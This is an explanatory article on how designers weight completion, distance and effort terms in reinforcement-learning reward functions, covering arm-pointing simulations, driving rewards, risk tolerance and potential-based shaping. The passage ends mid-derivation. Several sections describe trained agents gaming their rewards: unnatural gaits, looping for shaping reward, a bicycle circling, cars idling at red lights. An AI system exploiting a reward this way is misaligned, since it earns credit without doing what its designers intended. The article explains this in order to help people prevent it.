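# Balancing competing terms in hand-designed reward functions for reinforcement learning

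## What is a reward function with several terms, and why do designers write one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The agent learns from these rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

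The reward function is the formula that produces the number. In a game such as chess, the rules more or less supply it, since a win is worth a point. In most other tasks, a person has to write it, and that person usually cares about several things. A robot should finish the job, do it quickly, save energy, and avoid shaking hard enough to damage itself. The usual solution is to write one term for each aim, multiply each term by a number called its weight, and add up the results.

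### An arm that has to press a button

Some researchers in human–computer interaction train simulated people to use buttons, keyboards and virtual-reality controllers, to estimate how fast or tiring a design is to use before they test it on real people. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated arm such a task. The arm has a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist, and 26 muscles move it. It faces four coloured buttons and a display. The display shows one of the four colours, and the arm has four seconds to press the matching button hard enough to register.

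The simulation's state at any instant includes the angle and speed of each joint, the activation of each muscle, the position of the fingertip, and the colour on the display. The agent senses part of this state through a simulated camera, a touch sensor, and feedback from its own joints and muscles. It then takes an action, which here is a signal to every muscle. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it senses. For the arm, the policy is a neural network that takes in this sensory information and outputs muscle signals, with some randomness so that the agent keeps trying new movements.

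An episode starts with the arm hanging down, runs through ten trials, and ends. Then the simulation goes back to the start. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and training tries to make the return as large as possible on average. Most researchers discount later rewards:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so each later reward counts for a little less. Ikkala, Fischer and colleagues (2022) built the software that runs the button task. In *Breathing Life Into Biomechanical User Models*, their policies acted 20 times per simulated second during training. At that rate and with γ = 0.99, a reward of 8 counts for about 6.5 if the press comes after one second and about 5.4 if it comes after two. The agent therefore has a reason to hurry even if no term rewards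 speed. Details like this are easy to leave out of a publication, and in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ask researchers to report the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode along with the reward function.

The policy starts more or less random. The training algorithm runs it many times, checks which actions led to more return than expected, and makes those actions more likely. Selder and colleagues trained each policy for the button task for 35 million steps. A training run for an arm of this complexity takes 12 to 72 hours, so every change to the reward function is slow to test.

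### The reward and the task metric

The designer also needs a task metric, because a high return alone does not show that the arm performs well. A task metric is a measure of the trained policy that may differ from the reward. Selder and colleagues used two for the button task: the share of trials in which the arm pressed the right button, and the average time it took.

A designer could train on the metric directly, with a reward of 1 for a correct press and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto recommend something close to this in a standard textbook: the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve and leave open how. But *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that practitioners rarely do this, because such a reward is sparse and therefore hard to learn from. In the button task, an untrained policy sends near-random signals to 26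 muscles, and the arm twitches. It will very rarely reach the right one of four buttons and push it hard enough within four seconds. Almost every episode therefore returns zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish an attempt in which the finger stopped a centimetre short of the button from one in which the arm never left the body's side.

So designers often train on one quantity and judge by another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this separation explicit and showed that it can help. Their agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. They measured its fitness by counting the time steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.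 The best one gave a large reward when the agent was not hungry. When the agent was hungry, it subtracted 0.05 if the agent was also thirsty and 0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger penalised thirst in this way. The penalty had to be small, because some other reward functions made drinking too attractive, and the agent did badly on fitness even though it spent far more of its life not thirsty.

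*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, states the designer's problem in the same terms. The designer must find the reward function R for which training produces the policy with the highest expected fitness. The amount of reward the agent collects along the way does not matter in itself.

The gap between the two quantities can also cause problems. The same benchmark includes tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl, using reward functions supplied with the simulator. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and the two human raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. A second check depended less on the raters' taste. Hand-scripted controllers that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned a comparable reward. Earning high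 reward through behaviour the designer did not want is called reward hacking. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues from such cases that a reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

### Three kinds of term

Selder and colleagues write the reward at each time step in a general form that covers a good deal of the practice:

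r = w_bonus·f_bonus − w_distance·f_distance − w_effort·f_effort

Each f measures one thing and each w is a weight, zero or larger. A weight of zero removes its term.

The first term is a completion bonus. Its value, f_bonus, is 1 when the arm presses the correct button and 0 otherwise, which is the sparse reward described above. The designer only has to specify which states count as success.

The second is a guidance term. It depends on the distance d between fingertip and target, and it gives the agent information at every step, long before the first successful press. Selder and colleagues tried three versions: the distance itself, its square, and (1 − e^(−10d))/10, which Ikkala and colleagues had used before them. If d is in metres, the three penalties are 0.3, 0.09 and 0.095 at 30 centimetres, and 0.01, 0.0001 and about 0.0095 at one centimetre. The squared penalty is almost zero near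 the target, while the exponential one is fairly flat far away and steepest at the target. All three are smallest at the target, but they differ in how much the penalty drops as the finger moves closer from a given distance.

The third is an effort term, which penalizes actions for the exertion they require. It is useful because a body with many joints and muscles can bring a fingertip to the same button through infinitely many combinations of joint movements and muscle activations, most of which look nothing like the way a person moves. Penalizing large muscle signals rules out a lot of thrashing.

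Ikkala and colleagues give a complete example for a pointing task, in which the finger has to stay inside a target sphere for half a second. The agent gets a reward of 8 for a hit, nothing while the finger is inside the sphere but has not yet stayed long enough, and the exponential distance penalty everywhere else. At every step, it also gets a penalty for effort, measured as the sum of its squared muscle signals. An arm that hovers 30 centimetres from the target for the whole four seconds loses 0.095 on each of 80 steps, for a total of about 7.6 before discounting and without effort, which is nearly the value of a hit.

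Rewards for tasks other than moving an arm follow the same pattern. For a walking robot that should follow a commanded speed and save energy, the reward might contain one term that is largest when actual and commanded speed agree, minus a weight times the power its motors draw. The speed term measures success and also provides guidance, because the goal is to stay close to the right speed at each step, with no final moment at which the walking is done. For a language model that should answer questions correctly and briefly, the state is the question plus the text so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. The reward might be 1 for a correct final answer, minus a small amount per word as the effort term. A guidance term is harder to design here because a half-finished argument has no obvious distance from the right answer.

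Other tasks need many more terms. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car.

### Where the accuracy and effort terms come from

Movement scientists studied accuracy and effort in human movement long before anyone put them into a reward function for a simulated arm. They tend to speak of costs that the body minimises, which are equivalent to the rewards that a reinforcement-learning agent maximises, but with the opposite sign.

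The classic result on accuracy comes from *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (Fitts, 1954), which built on much earlier work by Woodworth. Sixteen men tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. Fitts varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. With plates two inches wide and four inches apart, a movement took 0.203 seconds on average. This rose to 0.260 seconds with one-inch plates, 0.372 with half-inch plates and 0.484 with quarter-inch plates. People slow down when they have to be precise, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Under Fitts's law, movement time increases linearly with log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width, so each halving of the width should add the same amount of time. Here the first halving adds only 0.057 seconds and the next two add 0.112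 each, so the relationship is not quite linear for the widest plates.

Ikkala and colleagues later tested whether their trained arm follows Fitts's law, using a slightly different version of the formula. It does to a good approximation, with a straight line accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in average movement time between groups of targets. Nothing in their reward refers to the law, so this is decent evidence that a few reward terms, together with a realistic body, can reproduce a regularity in human movement that the designer did not specify.

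What exactly the body economises on is less clear. Researchers have proposed the jerkiness of a movement (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes), the energy it consumes, and the rate of change of the torques that the muscles command at the joints. Selder and colleagues cite a study by Nakano and colleagues in which the last of these best explained the timing of real hand movements. Others have found that mixtures do better than any single cost. Fischer (2024), in *An Optimal Feedback Control Perspective on Human-Computer Interaction*, compared three composite costs against recordings of people pointing in mid-air, and the one that combined distance, muscle control and joint acceleration matched individual users best. Fischer used a planning method there and not reinforcement learning, but the costs carry over. Selder and colleagues took four effort terms from this literature:

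| Effort term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| DC | squared muscle signals |
| CTC | squared muscle signals, and squared changes in commanded torque |
| JAC | squared muscle signals, and squared joint accelerations |
| EJK | average muscle signal, jerk, and the work done by shoulder and elbow |

Three of the four are themselves weighted sums, so a designer who picks EJK has to balance muscle signals against jerk and work before balancing effort against the bonus.

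### How should the terms be balanced?

The motor-control literature helps designers choose reward terms but is much less help in setting their relative size. According to Selder and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that people try to reduce effort, but it is unclear how people reconcile this with the other goals of a task. When they began their study, Selder and colleagues also knew of no guidelines for designing and balancing reward terms in practical interaction tasks. After surveying the main ways to specify a reward, Roy (2024) concludes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no universal solution exists and that each application needs its own choice of tools.

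The choice of reward function can greatly affect whether the trained policy succeeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. Each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, since candidate reward functions can also differ in their terms. Selder and colleagues, by contrast, found wide ranges in which changing a weight hardly affected whether their arm succeeded. The questions are therefore how a designer should balance the terms, when the balance matters at all, and whether any answer holds beyond the task and training set-up in which it was found.

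## What does a weight decide?

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one thing the agent will give up for more of another. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 8 for each correct button press and a penalty of 1 for each unit of effort. A movement that produces one more correct press then raises the total reward if it takes fewer than eight extra units of effort.

What the agent trades are totals over a whole episode. Training maximises the return, and because the reward at each step is a weighted sum, the return is one too:

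return = w_bonus·F_bonus − w_distance·F_distance − w_effort·F_effort

Each capital F is the sum of the matching f over every step of the episode, with later steps counting for less if the designer uses discounting. Comparing the weights alone can be misleading, because one term may contribute to the reward once in an episode and another hundreds of times.

A driving reward that Liang and colleagues published in 2018, and that Knox and colleagues later critiqued, is an extreme case. Ten times a second, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. If it hits another vehicle, it loses 100. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that loss in a sixth of a second. A one-kilometre drive at that speed takes a minute and yields a total reward of 36,000.

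The same arithmetic applies to completion bonuses. A bonus of 8 adds 8 to the return if the agent can collect it only once, but 1,600 if the agent collects it at each of 200 steps, or about 690 with a discount factor of 0.99. In Selder and colleagues' button task, each correct press earns the bonus once, and a bonus weight of 8 worked well. They also trained the arm to keep its fingertip inside a moving sphere for ten seconds, with the bonus available at all 200 steps. In that task, a weight of 8 gave worse tracking than weights of 1 or less. They hypothesize that the larger accumulated sum is the reason.

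If a term keeps giving reward, an agent can also increase its total by putting off the goal. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents on a popular reward that adds up several terms, one of which rewards the car for matching an ideal speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a waiting car receives this reward at every step. Some policies learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red. Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward based on the percentage of the route completed instead, so the total for a drive is at most 100 however long it lasts.

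### Multiplying the weights and adding a constant

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this scaling among the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. A reward with three weights therefore involves only two independent choices. For example, Selder and colleagues' baseline for the button task used weights of 8 for the bonus, 1 for distance and 1 for effort, and weights of 16, 2 and 2 would give the same ranking.

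This result is about the best policy, but a training algorithm may find that policy more easily at one scale than at another. Some algorithms also add a small reward for random behaviour, and scaling up only the designer's weights makes that reward count for less.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states that in standard optimal control, adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not affect the optimal policy either. This depends on all episodes lasting equally long. A constant c adds c·T to the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps, which does not change the ranking of policies if T is the same for all of them. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined gives the car 1 at every step of a highway task that never ends. With the task's discount factor of 0.99, this adds 100 to every policy's return, so it does not affect which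 policy is best.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test environments, includes an example with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or it can enter the third, which ends the episode. With a reward of +1 per step, the agent should keep going for as long as possible. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes it −1 per step, and the agent should then end the episode at once.

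*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the reward of zero that an agent implicitly receives after an episode ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how to make that zero explicit by treating a finished episode as continuing forever in a state where every reward is zero. Adding a constant only to the rewards before the end changes how those steps compare with that state.

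Termination bias may have affected a study of a robot arm that has to bring its tip to a goal without hitting pillars and is penalised at every step. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy trained without the safety term under study collided 100 per cent of the time. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) attributes this to a failure to learn. But crashing early also avoids the remaining step penalties, so the reward itself could have contributed. In the final experiments, the arm could pass through pillars and received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one.

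For walking robots, designers often add a constant bonus for every time step on which the robot has not fallen over. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and tested all the policies on the reward without the bonus. The bonus of 1 was clearly the best. With no bonus, the agent had great difficulty finding even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other terms. The experiment covered only one walker and one learning algorithm, so these numbers mean little elsewhere.

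### A worked example

The following illustration is simple enough to solve by hand. An arm has to reach a target at distance D. It moves at constant speed and arrives after T seconds, so its speed is D/T. It pays w_t for each second until it arrives, and w_e times its squared speed for each second of movement. There is no discounting. The total cost of the reach is

cost = w_t·T + w_e·(D/T)²·T = w_t·T + w_e·D²/T

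Moving faster reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives w_t = w_e·D²/T², so the best duration and its cost are

T = D·√(w_e/w_t)  and  cost = 2D·√(w_t·w_e)

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the duration of the reach. The duration is proportional to the square root of the effort weight, so that weight has to quadruple for the duration to double.

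The arm can also stay where it is. Its effort penalty is then zero, and its time penalty adds up to w_t·H by the deadline H. Moving is better only if 2D·√(w_t·w_e) is less than w_t·H.

With w_t = 1, H = 4 and D = 1, the best reach has a total penalty of 2√w_e and standing still has a penalty of 4, so the arm moves as long as w_e is below 4. As w_e rises from near zero towards 4, the time the reach takes increases smoothly from almost zero to two seconds. Above 4, the arm does not move at all, so it never makes a three-second reach, although the deadline would allow one.

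If the target is twice as far away, the best reach incurs a penalty of 4√w_e, and the limit on w_e falls from 4 to 1. In general, the limit is proportional to 1/D², so an effort weight that works for near targets can be too large for far ones.

Adding a completion bonus of 2 can make moving better than standing still, but it does not change the best duration, because the arm gets the same 2 whenever it arrives. With w_t = 1, the bonus offsets two seconds of time penalty, so it affects the choice between moving and standing still as if the penalty for standing still were 6. The limits rise to 9 for the near target and 2.25 for the far one. The table gives the best duration for several effort weights.

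| Effort weight w_e | D = 1, no bonus | D = 1, bonus 2 | D = 2, no bonus | D = 2, bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | stays still | 2.8 s |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | stays still | stays still |
| 6 | stays still | 2.4 s | stays still | stays still |
| 10 | stays still | stays still | stays still | stays still |

How sensitive the arm is to the effort weight, w_e, depends on the task metric. Any change in w_e up to the limit affects completion time, but the success rate stays at 100 per cent until the limit and then drops to zero. A designer who tried only weights of 0.25, 2 and 3 on the near target would conclude that the effort weight hardly affects success.

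The time penalty in this example is the same every second, and it influences the arm only because it ends when the arm arrives. If it continued until the deadline whatever the arm did, the total time penalty would be the same for every behavior. Without a bonus, any effort weight above zero would then keep the arm still.

Real arms do not move at constant speed, and a trained policy may be far from the best one, but a similar dependence on distance appears in simulation. When Selder and colleagues gave a large weight to one of the effort terms they tested, their simulated arm pressed only the button closest to its starting position. Their earlier study of the same task, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), had already reported this result.

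### Reading a risk tolerance from the weights

When an action can go wrong, the weights also imply how much risk is acceptable. Few designers choose that number deliberately, but they can calculate it. Knox and colleagues do so with an idea from utility theory. Take a bad outcome, a middling one and a good one. For some probability p, an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble that ends well with probability p and badly otherwise. For a car that can stay parked or set off, this gives

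G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each kind of trip. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a successful trip returns 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. Then p = 50/150, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if the agent succeeds more than one time in three. With a crash at −100, it would have to succeed more than half the time. To raise the threshold to 99 per cent, the crash return would have to be −9,900, and for 99.9 per cent it would have to be −99,900. A penalty much larger than the other terms may therefore still permit many crashes.

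The indifference point p is the crash probability below which driving earns more, on average, than leaving the car parked. It does not predict how often the trained agent will crash. An agent that can drive without crashing earns 100 per trip, so it still has an incentive to avoid crashes.

The method works wherever the agent has a safe default and a risky alternative. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which a player can finish a level immediately or look for more points first and risk running out of time.

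### Nine published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these calculations to research on self-driving cars in 2021. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten fully described its task. For nine, they could estimate the return of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They left out discounting and filled gaps in the information with assumptions, such as a route length of one kilometre.

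Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for the crash than for staying parked. In the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car receives 1 for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues interpret the penalty for total collision damage as 0.00002, which equals the reward for moving two hundredths of a millimetre. Driving 500 metres and then wrecking the car returns 501, including small terms for speed and for leaving the lane, compared with 0 for staying parked.

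A successful trip returns 1,003 under the same reward, so crashing does lower the agent's return, mainly because it forfeits the rest of the route. The wrong ordering is a problem when the agent cannot reliably complete the trip, because the reward then favours setting off anyway. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

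The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly but still made very risky driving worthwhile. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1, a successful four-second crossing returns 0.8, and a crash halfway across returns −10.1. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 0.835, so crossing is better than waiting even for a car that crashes on almost one attempt in six.

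To compare such figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into kilometres per collision:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route in km

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ends in the crash. Isele and colleagues' reward comes out at 0.11 kilometres per collision. The most cautious of the nine, from a system called LeTS-Drive, comes out at 1.02. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the return of a LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward function as defined earlier in the same appendix gives about −2,342, which is the value that fits the published result.)

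As a human baseline, Knox and colleagues used the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to represent illegal blood alcohol levels. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than this drunk teenager. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The comparison is rough, since people don't report every bump to the police and a simulator may count them all, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

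Part of the difficulty is that distance, collisions and passenger comfort have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, because governments have already put prices on some of these outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a successful trip is worth $20 and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, driving is worthwhile only with more than 580,000 successful trips per fatal crash. People can dispute such prices, but they can do so before anyone trains a policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still listed the way driving rewards combine their objectives as a weakness, and proposed work on a framework for validating them.

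### Low crash penalties as a training aid

Knox and colleagues themselves discuss a practical defence of low crash penalties. An agent that has just started training crashes nearly every time it drives. If the crash penalty is very high, the agent correctly learns that it should not drive at its current level of skill. It then stops moving, gains no more driving experience, and never becomes good enough to earn more reward by driving than by staying still.

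In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) explain why a simulated car may freeze during training. A car that acts randomly is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so most of its early experience is negative. The algorithm then makes actions such as accelerating less likely. They recommend making sure the agent also gets enough positive rewards early in training, for example by having it explore more.

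Too high a penalty may also hurt an agent that does learn to move. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car has to recover from a skid without hitting anything. Its success rate was 81.8 per cent with a safety weight of 0.8 and lower with 1.2, possibly because the policy became too cautious. Lowering the weight on progress also reduced success.

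Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can raise the penalty during training. The penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the current policy drives, so it should increase as the policy improves. They propose first choosing a true reward with an acceptable risk tolerance, then starting training with a much smaller collision weight and gradually increasing it to its true value. The smaller weight would be a temporary form of reward shaping. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

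*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. A variable ρ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The collision and off-road penalties are multiplied by 1 + (λ − 1)·ρ, where λ is greater than 1, so they end up λ times as large as they started. A reward for making progress shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ until it disappears. Knox and colleagues' proposal is more demanding, because the final collision weight would have to match a level of risk that people actually accept.

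Other designers have kept the penalty low throughout training. Jaeger and colleagues subtract 1 for a collision and give 100 for a completed route, so that early in training the agent does not lose reward by starting to drive. A crash halfway along the route then returns about 49 and staying parked returns 0, so their reward would also fail the crash-versus-idle test. Their agent still outscored two earlier reinforcement-learning planners by a wide margin on a CARLA benchmark that penalises infractions, but it also trained on far more data than earlier work had used.

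Cornelisse and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, and the car can carry on after it crashes. Reaching the goal with one collision therefore returns 0.25, which is better than staying put. In 10,000 held-out traffic scenes, 99.8 per cent of cars reached their goals, and the collision rate was 0.44 per cent. Low crash penalties evidently don't have to produce reckless driving when the agent can learn to reach its goal without crashing. But the scenes last only nine seconds, and the cars crash about once every 30 minutes of driving, much more often than people do.

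Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, provide more direct evidence on the size of the penalty. They trained a single policy to control many simulated cars, drew each car's penalty weights at random between 0 and 1, and gave the policy those weights as an input. Cars with a very low off-road weight hit the road border much more often, but above a weight of about 0.25 the frequency stayed the same. They attribute this to cars having little to gain from hitting the border unless the weight is very low. At 36 km/h, a weight of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5 for hitting the border, which equals the reward for reaching two waypoints on the car's route.

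Collisions between cars also depended on both cars' collision weights. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a car in only 19 per cent of pairs. If one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference.

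## Can guidance be added without changing the goal?

In the button task, a designer usually adds a guidance term to speed up learning, not because they care how close the finger was before the press. Researchers call this reward shaping. But the policy with the highest return may then be one that collects the guidance reward and never presses the button.

### Rewarding steps in the right direction

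Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 15. An agent that keeps stepping forward and then back earns +1 on every second step, so it has 16 after 31 steps and can keep going. Even with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pacing forever is worth about 50 and the direct walk about 14.5.

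Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem while training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned a reward, while moving away from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

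### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This extra reward does not change which policies are optimal. Klassen points out in a lecture on the theorem that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

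To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode, discounting each as usual:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]
+ γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first line contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between every line and the next. After T steps, only two terms remain:

total shaping = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward does not depend on the route the agent took. The agent cannot influence where it started, so if the final term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change their ranking.

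In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so Φ is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 and stepping back earns −0.95, so each forward-and-back pair earns about 0.1. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against a common overstatement, noting that individual steps in a loop, or even the whole loop, can still carry some positive reward. But an agent cannot raise its return by looping, because pacing forever collects 5 in shaping reward, exactly as much as the direct walk does. The direct walk also reaches the goal, so its return is 14.6, compared with 5 for pacing.

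Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment behaves, no other kind of shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. Other kinds can still preserve them in particular settings, and Bahrpeyma reviews several.

Multiplying Φ by any weight gives another potential function, which cancels in the same way. So in principle, the designer does not have to balance a guidance term in this form against the bonus or the effort term.

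### The end of the episode

The cancellation leaves γ^T·Φ(s_T), which an agent may be able to influence by choosing where the episode ends. Suppose a car's potential is the distance it has covered, and a crash ends the drive. If the crash doesn't change the potential, a car that crashes after 500 metres keeps its shaping reward for those 500 metres. The usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, so that the crash step subtracts the shaping reward the car had accumulated.

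Papers disagree on whether the potential should also be zero when an episode reaches its time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, want it to be. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave it unchanged. They calculate that with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the discounted potential left over is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential. This bound would be much higher for short episodes.

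Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can give failed attempts the same total shaping reward, however close they came to the goal. An agent that stays at the start of the corridor for the whole episode receives +5 on its last step, because the potential jumps from −5 to 0. Without discounting, its total shaping reward equals that of an agent that stopped one step short of the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point about tasks that reward only the goal, where all failed attempts end up with the same return. It therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end and accepts losing the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

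### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem concerns the policy that training would find with unlimited time and a perfect algorithm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens with limited training. Their agent sees only nearby squares and must cross a 9-by-9 grid to reach a goal. To get there, it has to find the single opening in a line of lava or, in an easier version, a wall. They trained each policy for 3 million steps and ran each condition ten times.

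The first experiment rewarded progress without penalising retreat, as in the corridor. The agents learned neither task in any of the 20 runs and looped in almost every episode. They did learn when the same distance measure was used as a potential, but in the lava task this worked no better than having no guidance. The measure was the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava. A potential based on the shortest open path worked much better. Averaged over training, agents with the wider of two views succeeded in 84 per cent of test episodes with the path potential, 45 per cent with the straight-line potential and 56 per cent with no shaping. The path potential's advantage over no shaping was only borderline significant for these agents, but it was clearer for agents with the narrower view.

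Shaping also made the agents die more often early on. The potentials are negative and become zero in lava, so stepping into lava earns a reward. Under the straight-line potential, a step into lava halfway to the goal earns about +0.5, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. This evens out over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy. But during the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

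In the wall task with the narrower view, all ten unshaped runs learned, but three of the ten runs with the path potential never did, and this remains unexplained. In the failed runs, the agent collected more undiscounted reward by letting time run out than by reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that reaching the goal gave more, but two of ten runs still failed.

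Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain these effects. Many algorithms estimate the return each action will bring and update that estimate with experience. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose starting estimates are higher by the potential Φ. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, and a bad one takes time to unlearn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, so it is only a rough guide to how shaping affects neural networks.

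Even an ideal potential can fail to help. If Φ(s) is the return that the best policy would get from s onwards, every best action has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to an agent in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its starting estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Estimates that start too high make every untried action look better than the ones already tried, and estimates that start too low make the first action tried look good even if it is poor.

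### Why designers still use a plain distance penalty

Most designers instead subtract the distance to the target at every step, as in the button task. This is much safer than rewarding only forward steps, because an agent that paces in the corridor keeps losing reward and so has a strong incentive to reach the goal. But the total reward now depends on how long the agent takes, so the penalty also rewards speed.

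The constant-speed arm from the previous section shows how much this can matter. On the way to a target at distance D, its average remaining distance is D/2. A distance penalty with weight w_d per second therefore adds w_d·D/2 for each second of the reach:

cost = (w_t + w_d·D/2)·T + w_e·D²/T

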